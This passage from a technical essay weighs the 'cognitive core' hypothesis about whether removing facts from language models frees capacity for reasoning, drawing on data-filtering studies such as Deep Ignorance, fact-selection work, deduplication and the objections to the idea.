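Filtering the training data removes much more than 15 facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering as a way to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Many of these documents must have been harmless, because a second filter that also evaluated their content removed only about half as many in the final stage.

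The knowledge seems to have been absent from the filtered models, not just suppressed. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, far more than models that had learned the material and then received safety training. If such knowledge takes up capacity, the filtered models should therefore have had that capacity free from the beginning.

The filtered models also had an advantage unrelated to capacity, because they trained for the same number of tokens as the ordinary model and so repeated some of the remaining text. If the removed documents were of average length, the filtered models trained on about 9% more tokens from the remaining text than the ordinary model did.

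O'Brien and colleagues report only that they observed no loss of unrelated capabilities. They were checking for harm, and their benchmarks might have missed a small gain. Filtering did slightly improve predictions on general text in the much smaller models of Shilov and colleagues, but the filtered models had also been trained on more of that text.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied it, which does fit the idea of a cognitive core. They had therefore learned to work with the subject's material without storing the sensitive facts, as a model that relies on a library or search engine would need to.

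### Leaving out some facts so the model learns others

There is better evidence that facts compete with each other. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the training data contains more facts than a model can store, the model learns fewer facts accurately than its capacity would allow, especially when some facts are much more frequent than others.

Leaving facts out of the training data can increase the number of questions a model answers correctly. Suppose a model can store 800 bits, and the training data contains 200 facts of 8 bits each. If the model stores half of every fact, it narrows each answer from 256 options to 16, and guessing among those gives 200/16, or about 12, correct answers. With only 100 of the facts in the data, it could store them all and answer all 100 correctly. The model stores 800 bits in both cases, but part of a fact is rarely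 enough to answer a question about it.

Ye and colleagues use the training loss to choose which data to keep. Their method limits the number of facts in the training data and evens out how often each one appears. On an annotated version of Wikipedia, a model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts about named things with this method as with standard training. It matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the data.

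Leaving knowledge out did help the model here, which supports the idea that capacity is limited more directly than any of the editing experiments do. But the model lost some facts and gained others, so the result does not show that reasoning would improve.

Storage capacity may not have been the main limit in the Wikipedia experiment. If the small model matched the large one by learning 1.3 times as many facts, then with standard training the large model had learned only about 1.3 times as many facts as the small one, despite having 12 times as many parameters. The difference would have been much larger if storage were the only limit. Selection also allows each remaining fact to receive more of the training, which may matter as much as the freed capacity. The junk-data experiments in the section on storage had a similar ambiguity.

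Removing duplicate documents is a more familiar way to reduce memorisation. According to the review of earlier work in *FictionalQA* (2025), careful deduplication often also improves a model's overall performance, and too much repetition can make it worse. But a duplicate contains no new information, so removing it need not reduce what the model knows. The model can train on other text instead, and it avoids memorising a passage word for word through repetition.

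The same review notes that models tend to do better on knowledge tests about subjects that appear more often in training. Repetition can therefore help or harm a model, depending on whether it helps the model learn a useful fact or only memorize the exact text.

### Objections to a cognitive core

Facts may be part of reasoning. The edited OLMo model could plan a solution to a word problem and still fail because it got a sum wrong. In Michaud and colleagues' small networks, learning a complex skill depended on first learning simpler ones. A supporter of the cognitive core could reply that a calculator can do the sum and a database can supply the fact. Zhao and colleagues' results support this for birth dates and similar details, which their models handled better after the details were moved out of the weights.

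Those details are the easiest knowledge to move, because they fit into a form such as "Napoleon, birth date, 1769". A model also needs enough knowledge of a subject to produce the right query. Zhao and colleagues warn that moving common or easily inferred facts may harm general abilities. They found no such harm in their tests, but they had marked only facts that fit this form, and they consider broader knowledge an open problem.

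Leaving text out can also keep a model from learning skills the text would have taught. Biology articles contain arguments, numbers and explanations as well as facts, and Shilov and colleagues found that filtering them out made models worse at related subjects. The lookup method partly avoids this because the model still trains on the whole article except the answers supplied by the database. Most facts in ordinary text are harder to separate from their explanations than those answers are.

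It is also unclear how many large models are short of storage capacity. By the earlier estimate, 20 million invented biographies would fill only about 7% of the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters. But training data usually contains much more than a model can store, so even a large model may have useful things left to learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* argues that a model's factual knowledge may not grow in proportion to its size when the facts are mixed with web text. The objection is also weaker for a model with a few billion parameters, the size Karpathy has in mind.

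These replies show only that the model could use extra capacity for something, which may just be more facts. Developers would have to change the training data or the objective to get the model to use that capacity for reasoning. The same change might also improve an ordinary model without removing any of its knowledge.

Without further training, an edited model can't reuse any capacity the edit frees. Goodfire suggests applying the edit and then training a few desirable abilities back in. To test the capacity hypothesis this way, researchers would need to give the same training to an unedited copy and a copy with random losses. To support the hypothesis, the edited model would have to beat both on reasoning tasks that the training did not cover.
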